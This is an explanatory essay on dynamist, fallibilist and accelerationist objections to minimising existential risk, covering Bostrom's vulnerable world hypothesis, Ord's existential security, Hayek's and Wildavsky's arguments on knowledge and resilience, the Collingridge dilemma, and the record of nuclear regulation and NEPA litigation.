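# Dynamist and Accelerationist Objections to Minimizing Civilizational Risk

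## Existential security and the proposals its critics reject

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers, many of them at Oxford, have argued that humanity should reduce such risks to a very low level, keep them there, and prioritize this over almost any other aim. Their proposals range from security checks in biology laboratories to a worldwide halt on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

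Several groups oppose the aim of existential security. Dynamists prefer open-ended experiment and competition to a planned outcome. Fallibilists hold that any belief may be mistaken, and that knowledge grows when people find and correct errors. Libertarian economists doubt that a central authority could know enough to steer technology safely. Effective accelerationists, whose movement began in 2022, want growth and AI to go faster with little central control. These critics all fear that a civilisation bent on minimising risk would shut down the experiments that make it both richer and safer. Whether the fear is justified depends a good deal on the specific measure, because advocates of existential security have proposed very different ones.

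### What the advocates want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity could go extinct early, stagnate permanently without gaining the technological powers open to it, gain them in a hopelessly flawed way, or gain them and then ruin its prospects. Dynamists dread permanent stagnation, which Bostrom considered about as serious as extinction. He also reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment.

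*The Precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) is the best-known book on the subject. Much of its opening chapter praises what farming, science and industry did for poverty and lifespans, but Ord worries that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom since the atomic bomb. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine off Cuba ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The launch was prevented only because the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused his consent. Because people cannot go through such events many times and learn from the failures, Ord concludes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error". This conflicts with nearly everything dynamists believe about how people learn.

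Ord calls the goal existential security. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes his definition, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", and his warning that a target of zero would be impossible and perhaps counter-productive. Keeping the risk low matters as much as lowering it. At a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead began at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on), humanity would have a little over a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

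Why put this ahead of economic growth? A small calculation carries most of the argument. Suppose, as Bostrom does in his most conservative estimate, that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at a time. If each lives about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point then saves, on average, a hundredth of them:

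0.01 × 10^16 = 10^14 lives, or ten million years of human history.

If faster growth brings every future improvement forward by ten years, it adds at most ten good years for a billion people, equivalent to 10^8 lives. The benefit of the cut in risk is a million times larger, and space settlement would increase the difference.

That ratio, however, holds only if humanity also survives later dangers. With a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, the expected future shrinks to about 10,000 years, and a one-point cut in this century's risk adds 100 years. That still exceeds the gain from ten years of faster growth, but only by a factor of ten. The astronomical numbers therefore depend on something like existential security, and they do not by themselves show that anyone knows how to reach it.

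The calculation also counts people who do not yet exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considered only people now alive, who have on average some 40 years left. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone stayed below 97 per cent, since 0.03 × 1,400 is roughly 40. Bostrom was exploring one moral standpoint and left the impersonal one for later work, but changing whose lives count led the same author to very different advice about speed.

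Taking the impersonal standpoint, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not think it absolute, and some who share his concern for the far future think it wrong, including William MacAskill and Guive Assadi in *Against Maxipok* (2026). The related essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example that any dynamist could have written. In it, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, lowering the value of all future civilisation by 5 per cent. Maxipok favours the world government, but simple expected value does not, because a 99 per cent chance of the full value is worth more than a certainty of 95 per cent of it.

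### The vulnerable world hypothesis

World government is in the discussion largely because of another paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

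Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary widely, and some people (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so devastation need not be existential.

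He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable, and illustrates each with an invented case.

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. With enough people able to do it, somebody will.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Only powerful states can do the damage, but whoever attacks first escapes largely unhurt, so fear pushes both sides towards war.
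- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Millions of people each gain a little from an act that does slight harm, and the total is ruinous, say a warming of 15 or 20 degrees.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A physics experiment that careful people judge safe turns out to destroy the planet.

The last is more plausible than it sounds. In the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, other physicists had relied on calculation to rule out an atomic bomb setting fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the atmospheric one.

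Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising" and says a complete halt would be so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He thinks changing human motives would help only slightly. That leaves two broad remedies: preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement. To show how far policing might go, he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

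Bostrom claims in this paper that nobody has grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false, but he regards its truth as an open question. He also claims that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require both surveillance and world government. In his view, this gives a "pro tanto" reason for them, which other reasons may outweigh, and he does not claim that they would be desirable on balance. He raises the dynamist objection himself, noting that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

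But he also argues that society may need to build the surveillance system in advance and hold it in reserve, because a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" but says the risk might be worth accepting, so critics who object to that passage are responding to an argument he actually makes.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) used the name Friendly World Hypothesis for the rival view that capabilities which make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governance stays as weak as it is. He had assumed this for most of his life, along with the belief that society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol or asbestos. He came to doubt the hypothesis partly through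 cases like that of an imagined planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they had enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the deserts alight, and the fire would sustain itself by breaking down the carbon dioxide. Their long record of harmless discoveries would have given them almost no evidence of the danger. The example shows that a vulnerable world is physically possible, but not how likely Earth is to be one.

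### The long reflection

The long reflection is a further stage that would follow existential security. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it takes any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill, who popularised the idea, would begin it once extinction risk was close to zero. Ord suggests it would last centuries or more, and says that life and progress in most areas would carry on meanwhile. So when he writes in *The Precipice* that security is "the task of our time" and "The rest can wait", he means that choosing and pursuing an ideal future can wait. The economist Robin Hanson nonetheless called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea".

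### Targeted measures and general stasis

Judging the critics fairly requires separating targeted risk reduction from general stasis, which the debate tends to conflate. A measure is targeted if it specifies its hazard, has an observable trigger so that people can tell in advance when it applies, can be reversed by the authorities if the danger proves unreal or a better remedy turns up, and leaves other work free. Under general stasis, innovation as such slows, stops or depends on prior permission. Bostrom gives a clear example of targeting when he advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, which would make bombs easier to build in return for, at best, slightly cheaper nuclear power. A measure can meet all four conditions and still be useless, but the case against it has to rest on more than an argument against general stasis.

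DNA synthesis screening comes closest to meeting all four. Under screening, the firms that make custom DNA for laboratories compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The trigger is a match or a suspicious customer, a regulator can remove a sequence from the list, and most biologists would notice little difference. Bostrom suggests that society could go further and leave synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers, rather than let anybody buy a synthesis machine. This would address the same hazard, but it would also keep a general-purpose tool from people with harmless plans, and it would be harder to undo once the market for the machines had gone.

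Safety tests for the largest AI models also start out fairly targeted. An evaluator might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the rule might apply only above a stated amount of training computation. Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. The design of the test matters more than the threshold. A rule remains targeted if it states which result counts as a failure and what the developer must then do. But if the developer has to persuade an official that the model is safe, with no stated standard of proof, the developer in effect needs a licence to innovate. AI laws drafted since 2023 differ on these details.

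A worldwide AI pause is harder to classify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reports that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The ban targets a specific hazard and would leave technologies such as vaccines and reactors alone. Within AI, however, it would be close to stasis, since it would cover research as well as finished systems and has no fixed date or test for ending. In Bostrom's own models, which count only people now alive, the best course is mostly to move quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. Unless the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow, the best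 delay is usually under ten years. A longer wait reduces the transition risk of the launch itself, but people keep dying of other causes, and the state risk from other dangers accumulates. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism and called that position abhorrent. A short pause with an agreed end would at least be easier to reverse than the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

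The most extreme proposal is the centuries-long halt to irreversible change that the long reflection would require. Ord's version leaves most work free, and he would prefer a commitment that is very hard to overturn, like a constitution, to one that nobody could ever undo. Its weakness is that irreversibility can't be measured, so somebody would have to judge, case by case, whether a new technology or settlement might fix humanity's course for good. One reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could stop a person or state from acting alone, and suggested that only a totalitarian world government could do it. MichaelA replied that people would be free to do minor things and things already known to be good, but conceded that nobody had a detailed answer on enforcement. The halt would not ban innovation, but it could make much of it wait for permission if the judges interpreted "irreversible"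 broadly.

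## Dispersed knowledge and trial and error, 1945–1988

Judging whether a new technology would cause an "irreversible" change requires knowing who would use it, for what, and how it might go wrong. Critics of existential security doubt that any authority could know all this. They draw on older arguments by Friedrich Hayek about economic planning and Aaron Wildavsky about safety. Neither man was writing about human extinction, so their arguments may not fully apply to it.

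### Why a planner cannot collect what people know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody has all the information needed to calculate the best use of an economy's resources, because it exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. Economists of the 1940s often assumed that this information, including everyone's preferences and all the available means, was given. For Hayek, the dispute was over whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves. He did not object to planning itself, since anyone who decides how to use resources is planning. He thought the better system was whichever made fuller use of what people already knew.

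Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He admitted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. But he argued that much useful knowledge is of the second kind. One person knows of a machine that is not fully used, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper earns his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. Hayek considered such knowledge as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique.

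People can't report all their local knowledge to a central office, partly because the office would need it as statistics. To compile statistics, clerks must lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also change daily. National totals look steady only because people keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. A board that gathered all the facts before issuing orders would act too late. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

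That man still needs to fit his plans to everyone else's, and Hayek argued that prices help him do so. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users economise without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, so people look for substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without being ordered to, and perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek claimed only that people move in the right direction, not that the adjustment is perfect.

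A ministry that licensed every new technology would face this knowledge problem in full, because the value of an invention depends on local uses that officials could not list. The argument has much less force against a rule about a known hazard. Hayek was prepared to leave scientific knowledge to experts, and this includes knowledge of which viruses spread through the air or how much plutonium makes a bomb. Prices are also a poor guide to danger. The price of tin rises when its users compete for it, but the price of synthetic DNA leaves out the harm it might cause to strangers, unless the law makes somebody pay for that harm. DNA synthesis screening fits Hayek's division of knowledge fairly well, because experts draw up the list of dangerous sequences and each firm checks its own customers.

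### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied trial and error to safety. Soon after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). The letter attacked the rule named in its title, under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. He argued that the rule in effect forbids new things, because nobody can know beforehand how they will turn out, and he was certain that the steam engine would have failed it. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people use them, discover the faults and correct them. A society that runs fewer trials therefore leaves more of its errors uncorrected.

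His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a general contrast between anticipation and resilience. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes the book's definitions of both. Anticipation is "control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. Banning the sale of a drug is an example of anticipation, while a biomedical industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

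In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) identified three premises behind its preference for resilience. The first is that certainty is never available. The second is that the same objects bring both safety and harm. In a broadcast interview, Michael Phillips's *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky gave the example of chlorine in drinking water. It forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but people who drink unchlorinated water fall ill in other ways. The third premise is the "rule of sacrifice", that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If a government rescues every large firm from bankruptcy, for instance, the economy loses some of its ability to adapt.

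Wildavsky also argued that too much anticipation could make a catastrophe more likely. In the 1979 letter he wrote that people can imagine endless evils, few of which occur, so trying to guard against them all means spending mostly on false alarms. The expense drives out small competitors and leaves large organisations in charge, which tend to respond to trouble in the same way. When an unexpected danger arrives, they are likely to be wrong together, with fewer resources left for recovery. Wildavsky's answer was variety, so although he defended nuclear power against the demand for guarantees, he said he would want to limit it if it looked like dominating the energy industry.

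Resilience depends on accumulated resources, which links it to wealth. Wildavsky's slogan was "richer is safer", and he and Adam Wildavsky supported it with figures in an article on risk for Econlib. American deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 22 in 2003, and deaths from typhoid fell from 27 to almost none. They also cited Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If poverty kills, an expensive regulation can also kill by making people poorer. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, took from Wildavsky the minimum test that a safety rule must save more people than it kills.

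Martin Katzman (1988), in a sympathetic review of *Searching for Safety*, thought the slogan too simple. He agreed that wealth brings safety on average but doubted that a little more of it always does. Infant mortality was higher in the United States than in most industrialised countries, and people lived much longer in relatively poor Utah than in wealthier Nevada. Short added that governments had helped reduce mortality by monitoring public health, a form of anticipation. The typhoid figure is an example, since cities reduced the disease largely by filtering and chlorinating their water.

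Wildavsky also reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far, since many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered. And a long decline in everyday deaths is poor evidence about the risk of a rare event that could kill a large part of humanity, just as the safety record on Nielsen's planet of magnesium deserts was poor evidence about the danger of fire.

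### When Wildavsky preferred anticipation

Wildavsky supported prevention in some cases. By Short's account, he would choose anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know well how to respond. If only one of these conditions held, he still leaned towards resilience. In the Phillips interview, he said that before choosing anticipation, people should know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that is no worse than the disease. He gave public-health measures as an example.

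His earlier writing gives a different condition. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society whose institutions had such a bad reputation, or whose surroundings seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from. The 1979 letter likewise allowed for guarding against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and leaving the rest to resilience.

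Knowledge and recoverability are separate standards that can conflict. Suppose an invention might ruin a civilisation through a mechanism that nobody yet understands. Poor knowledge favours resilience, but resilience is no use to a society that cannot recover. Bostrom's black ball is such a case. Wildavsky came closest to addressing it when he discussed the release of genetically engineered organisms in an interview with Phillips. He said that even the severest critics thought an accident unlikely and that nobody had so much as caught a cold from the work, while the benefits included frost-resistant crops and help for millions of people with genetic defects. That is a reasonable answer about frost-resistant crops, but it assumes that the people altering the organism want it to be harmless.

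### Early control is blind and late control is hard

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and once they can see the consequences, control has become "costly and slow". The early ignorance is hard to avoid because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out in the *UCLA Law Review*, young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life. By then, other things depend on them. A city that has spread out around the car, for example, cannot easily do without it, even if its residents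 learn that exhaust fumes are harmful.

People can cite the Collingridge dilemma to support either early regulation or delay. A regulator who fears that a technology will become entrenched can argue for acting at once, while a company that fears clumsy rules can argue for waiting, since any early rule would be guesswork. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) introduces the dilemma as the extreme difficulty of putting genies back in their bottles, which makes it sound like a case for acting early. But the other half of the dilemma is that regulators know little about a technology's effects early on, and the dilemma doesn't show whether acting too early or too late is worse. That depends on what the technology could do and how hard the rule would be to repeal.

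Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose errors people can find quickly and correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several options open, avoiding high fixed costs and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle, and thought society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. Wildavsky would have agreed with much of this, but Collingridge was warier of competition. He thought that rival firms or countries racing to perfect the same technology may stop looking for alternatives.

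His advice applies to rules as well as machines. It favours a licence that lapses after five years over a treaty with no end date. It is also a reason not to release anything that can't be recalled, however small the project that produced it.

### A faulty kettle and an engineered pathogen

People learn from a mistake only if enough of them survive it, somebody notices it, and somebody can trace it to its cause. Hayek and Wildavsky could mostly take these conditions for granted. For example, a manufacturer who wastes tin loses money and soon finds out why.

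A hypothetical firm sells 100,000 kettles with a faulty thermostat, and ten of them start fires each month. A fire investigator identifies the model from a burnt kettle. Shops stop selling it, the maker recalls it, courts award damages, and rival firms check their own thermostats. If the recall comes three months late, there are 30 more fires. That is dreadful for the households, but the damage grows in proportion to the delay and is limited by the number of kettles sold.

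If cases of an engineered virus doubled every three days, one infection left unchecked would become about 1,000 in 30 days and about a million in 60. A month's delay would therefore multiply the harm by about a thousand. Doctors might at first mistake the illness for influenza. Even after they recognised it, investigators might be unable to tell whether it came from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature, and so would not know what to correct. The threat of damages won't deter a terrorist, and a small laboratory could never pay them. Most of the victims would have had no part in the experiment, which strengthens Short's complaint that Wildavsky added up society's total gains and said little about who bears the losses.

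The rule of sacrifice also fails here, because it requires that a part can fail without causing the whole to fail. Short made a similar point about backup systems, which divide a risk only if they fail independently. If the virus could infect only the person who made it, Wildavsky's argument would apply to it as well as it does to the kettle.

Plenty of ordinary products fall between these extremes. Society can survive a chemical that causes cancer after 20 years, but the harm is hard to see and harder to trace to its source, and Short noted that the law of damages had done little to deter companies from causing such delayed injuries. Expert opinion can also hide an error. Genus and Stirling recount that in the 1930s the findings of one leading authority on environmental lead came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Trial and error did not correct it promptly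 because the people in charge of the trial were not looking for the right thing.

Resilience can still help against disease. Wildavsky's example in the Phillips interview was AIDS. As far as he knew, nobody had foreseen it, and a vigorous biotechnology industry was a great asset against it. How much resilience helps depends on the threat. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* cites Venice during the Black Death as a case where both approaches seem to have worked, but suggests that for some other catastrophic threats, such as AI, lowering the probability may do more good than building resilience.

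DNA synthesis screening for known pathogens comes close to satisfying even Wildavsky's stricter condition. Biologists know which sequences are dangerous, and screening burdens honest customers little, though nobody can predict who will place a dangerous order or when. A new pathogen unlike any on the list would get through. People would then have to rely on rapid detection, vaccines and treatments, and a general halt to biological research would leave them with less of each.

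## Whether narrow safety rules stayed narrow: nuclear power, genetic engineering and ozone since 1970

Critics who accept DNA synthesis screening for known pathogens may still worry that it will lead to broader rules. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, described this worry in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that environmentalists won the specific legal powers they wanted from the American law on environmental review, but that those powers later came to serve the ordinary incentives of government. He added that arguing for one rule increases fear of a technology, and that other people can use this fear to support quite different rules.

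The claim that narrow safety rules spread can be tested against the record of particular rules. A narrow rule has spread if it comes to obstruct harmless work, if regulators keep tightening it long after doing so has stopped making anyone noticeably safer, or if people use it for ends other than safety. High cost alone does not show that a rule has spread, since some dangers are expensive to control.

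### American reactors

Nuclear power is the critics' favourite example, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made it central to his case against precaution. American reactors did become much more expensive. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Between 1971 and 1978, the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 to 143.

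The most detailed study of the causes is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020). Across 107 American plants, they found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Building the same design repeatedly did not help; for three of the four standard designs that utilities had built in quantity, the first plant was the cheapest. They also divided the cost of a typical plant into 61 accounts and found that 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision.

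To estimate the effect of safety rules, they modelled one part of the plant that they could reconstruct from drawings: the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety inspection and supervision that interfered with work on site. Other causes included a new design with much thicker steel, and a fall in productivity that had little to do with safety. Workers surveyed at six plants, for instance, lost a lot of time waiting for tools and materials.

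The 30 per cent figure describes one building over four decades, and that building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. The Institute for Progress nevertheless presents it as the least that regulation added to plant costs between 1976 and 1988. For the building itself, the figure is probably too low. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the thicker steel as research and development, although safety was one of the designers' aims, and they accepted that regulation might have contributed indirectly to poor morale and slow work. A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress attributed a 176 per cent rise in the cost of whole plants from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s to regulation. The share for the whole industry could therefore be well above a third, but nobody has measured it convincingly.

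*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues instead from the timing of two jumps in cost. The first followed a 1971 federal court ruling, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that reactor licensing had to include a broad environmental review. Licensing stopped for two years, and the reactors finished under the new rules cost about 25 per cent more and took over two years longer to build. The second followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

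The timing is suggestive, but labour and materials also became much more expensive in the 1970s, as the Breakthrough Institute concedes. *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) objected that the data behind the analysis were unpublished and selective, and that the source for the French figures understated costs. This objection matters most for comparisons between countries. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that rising costs were an American policy choice, since several other countries avoided them. But some of the countries with the best records on cost are in Asia, where independently checked cost data are scarce.

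Some of the new rules corrected real mistakes. Designers had ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of cables. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* accepts that such experience gives the standards some justification. Wildavsky wanted mistakes to be found and fixed in this way. But regulators often applied the fixes to half-built plants, so crews tore out finished work and waited for new drawings, and a small change to one system could disrupt several others.

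Regulators also had no obvious point at which to stop tightening the rules. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the two million people living within 50 miles to an average dose of about 2 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and later studies found no detectable effect on their health. Radiation is easy to measure, but any harm from very small doses is too rare to observe, so no study could show that a plant was already safe enough. In that sense the critics are right about American reactors, even if regulation caused only part of the rise in cost.

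### The shutdowns in Japan and Germany

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and within 14 months every reactor in Japan had stopped. Electricity companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices, by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used these differences to estimate how many people died because heating had become more expensive.

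The researchers used monthly data from 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. When prices rose by 10 per cent, households cut their electricity use by about 3 per cent, with a stronger response in winter than in summer. Mortality rose in months with more hours below freezing, and it rose further when electricity was expensive. From this they calculated that higher prices caused about 320 additional deaths a year, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. The cities held 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere responded in the same way. For comparison, they cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

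They concluded that the price rises killed more people than the accident. That conclusion depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country, since the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation combined. The comparison is also odd, because closing reactors after the accident could not save anyone from it. The benefit of the shutdown was a lower risk of another accident, which the study does not estimate. The study also leaves out deaths from the pollution that the extra fossil fuel produced, and counting them would make the shutdown look worse.

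In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) mainly studied how closing ten of Germany's 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017 affected pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict what each power station would have produced with and without the closures. The policy reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and most of the rest came from gas and net imports.

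They then used published estimates of the harm done by large European coal plants to convert the additional fuel into emissions, and the emissions into deaths. They estimated over 1,100 extra deaths and a total social cost of $12 billion a year. A check against pollution monitors near the plants gave about half as much damage from early deaths, so the death toll is uncertain by at least a factor of two. In the version published in 2022, with data to 2019, Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still found that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

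These studies are good evidence that stopping a useful technology can kill people, but weaker evidence that narrow rules spread. Germany's anti-nuclear movement, which dates from the 1970s, wanted to end nuclear power, not to make it safer. One government agreed on a complete phase-out around 2000, and the next postponed it, then brought it forward again in response to Fukushima. This gives some support to Robin Hanson's fear that nations will copy one another's rules. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out, and suggests that people notice the danger of an accident far more readily than deaths from air pollution, which nobody can trace to a particular chimney. Japan fits the critics' claim better, since a disaster at one coastal site led the country to idle reactors nationwide.

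### Environmental review in the courts

The Calvert Cliffs ruling was based on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. Dobkin (2025) explains in *NEPA Narrowed* that the act requires agencies to take a "hard look" at the likely effects of a major project before approving it, but does not limit what federal projects may do to the environment. Opponents who think a review was not thorough enough can sue, and decades of lawsuits have made the reviews longer and more expensive. The disclosure law has thus become a way to delay or stop projects.

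*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, by Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University, covers 355 large projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued before construction over 28 per cent of those that needed a full impact statement. Solar projects had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds, compared with half for pipelines and 38 per cent for wind. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports a lower rate for solar (almost a third) and a higher one for wind (half). Samples this small can produce large differences, but both papers show that people regularly use an environmental law against clean energy.

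Defenders of the act cite a much smaller number, the 0.22 per cent of review decisions that end up in court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* replies that the total includes a huge number of routine actions that are exempt from detailed study and that almost nobody challenges. Both figures can be right, because the act barely affects most federal decisions but heavily burdens large energy projects.

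Most of the lawsuits fail. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that agencies won about 80 per cent of cases, and that non-governmental organisations, including campaign groups, had brought 72 per cent of the cases. The ten groups that most often challenged forest management lost 77 per cent of their cases, but those cases still delayed the projects by an average of 3.7 years. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, criticised the study's methods and suggested that its comparisons between kinds of case might be badly wrong. Whatever the exact figures, opponents have an incentive to sue when delay is enough to ruin a project, because they can then stop it without winning in court.

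In May 2025, after 55 years, the Supreme Court substantially narrowed the environmental reviews, ruling 8–0 in a case about a railway in Utah. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that judges must defer more to agencies, and that an agency need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his opinion that opponents "may not always be entirely motivated by concern for the environment", as quoted in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority had relied too much on policy arguments.

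Congress has been slower. A bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026 would shorten the reviews, but Jones (2026) reports in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* that critics worry it would also reduce scrutiny of real environmental harm. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November, according to Geman (2026) in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, but the House and the president still had to act.

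NEPA is therefore a strong example of a power that people reuse for other ends, but it was not a narrow rule. It never named a hazard and covers any significant effect on the environment, which almost every large project has.

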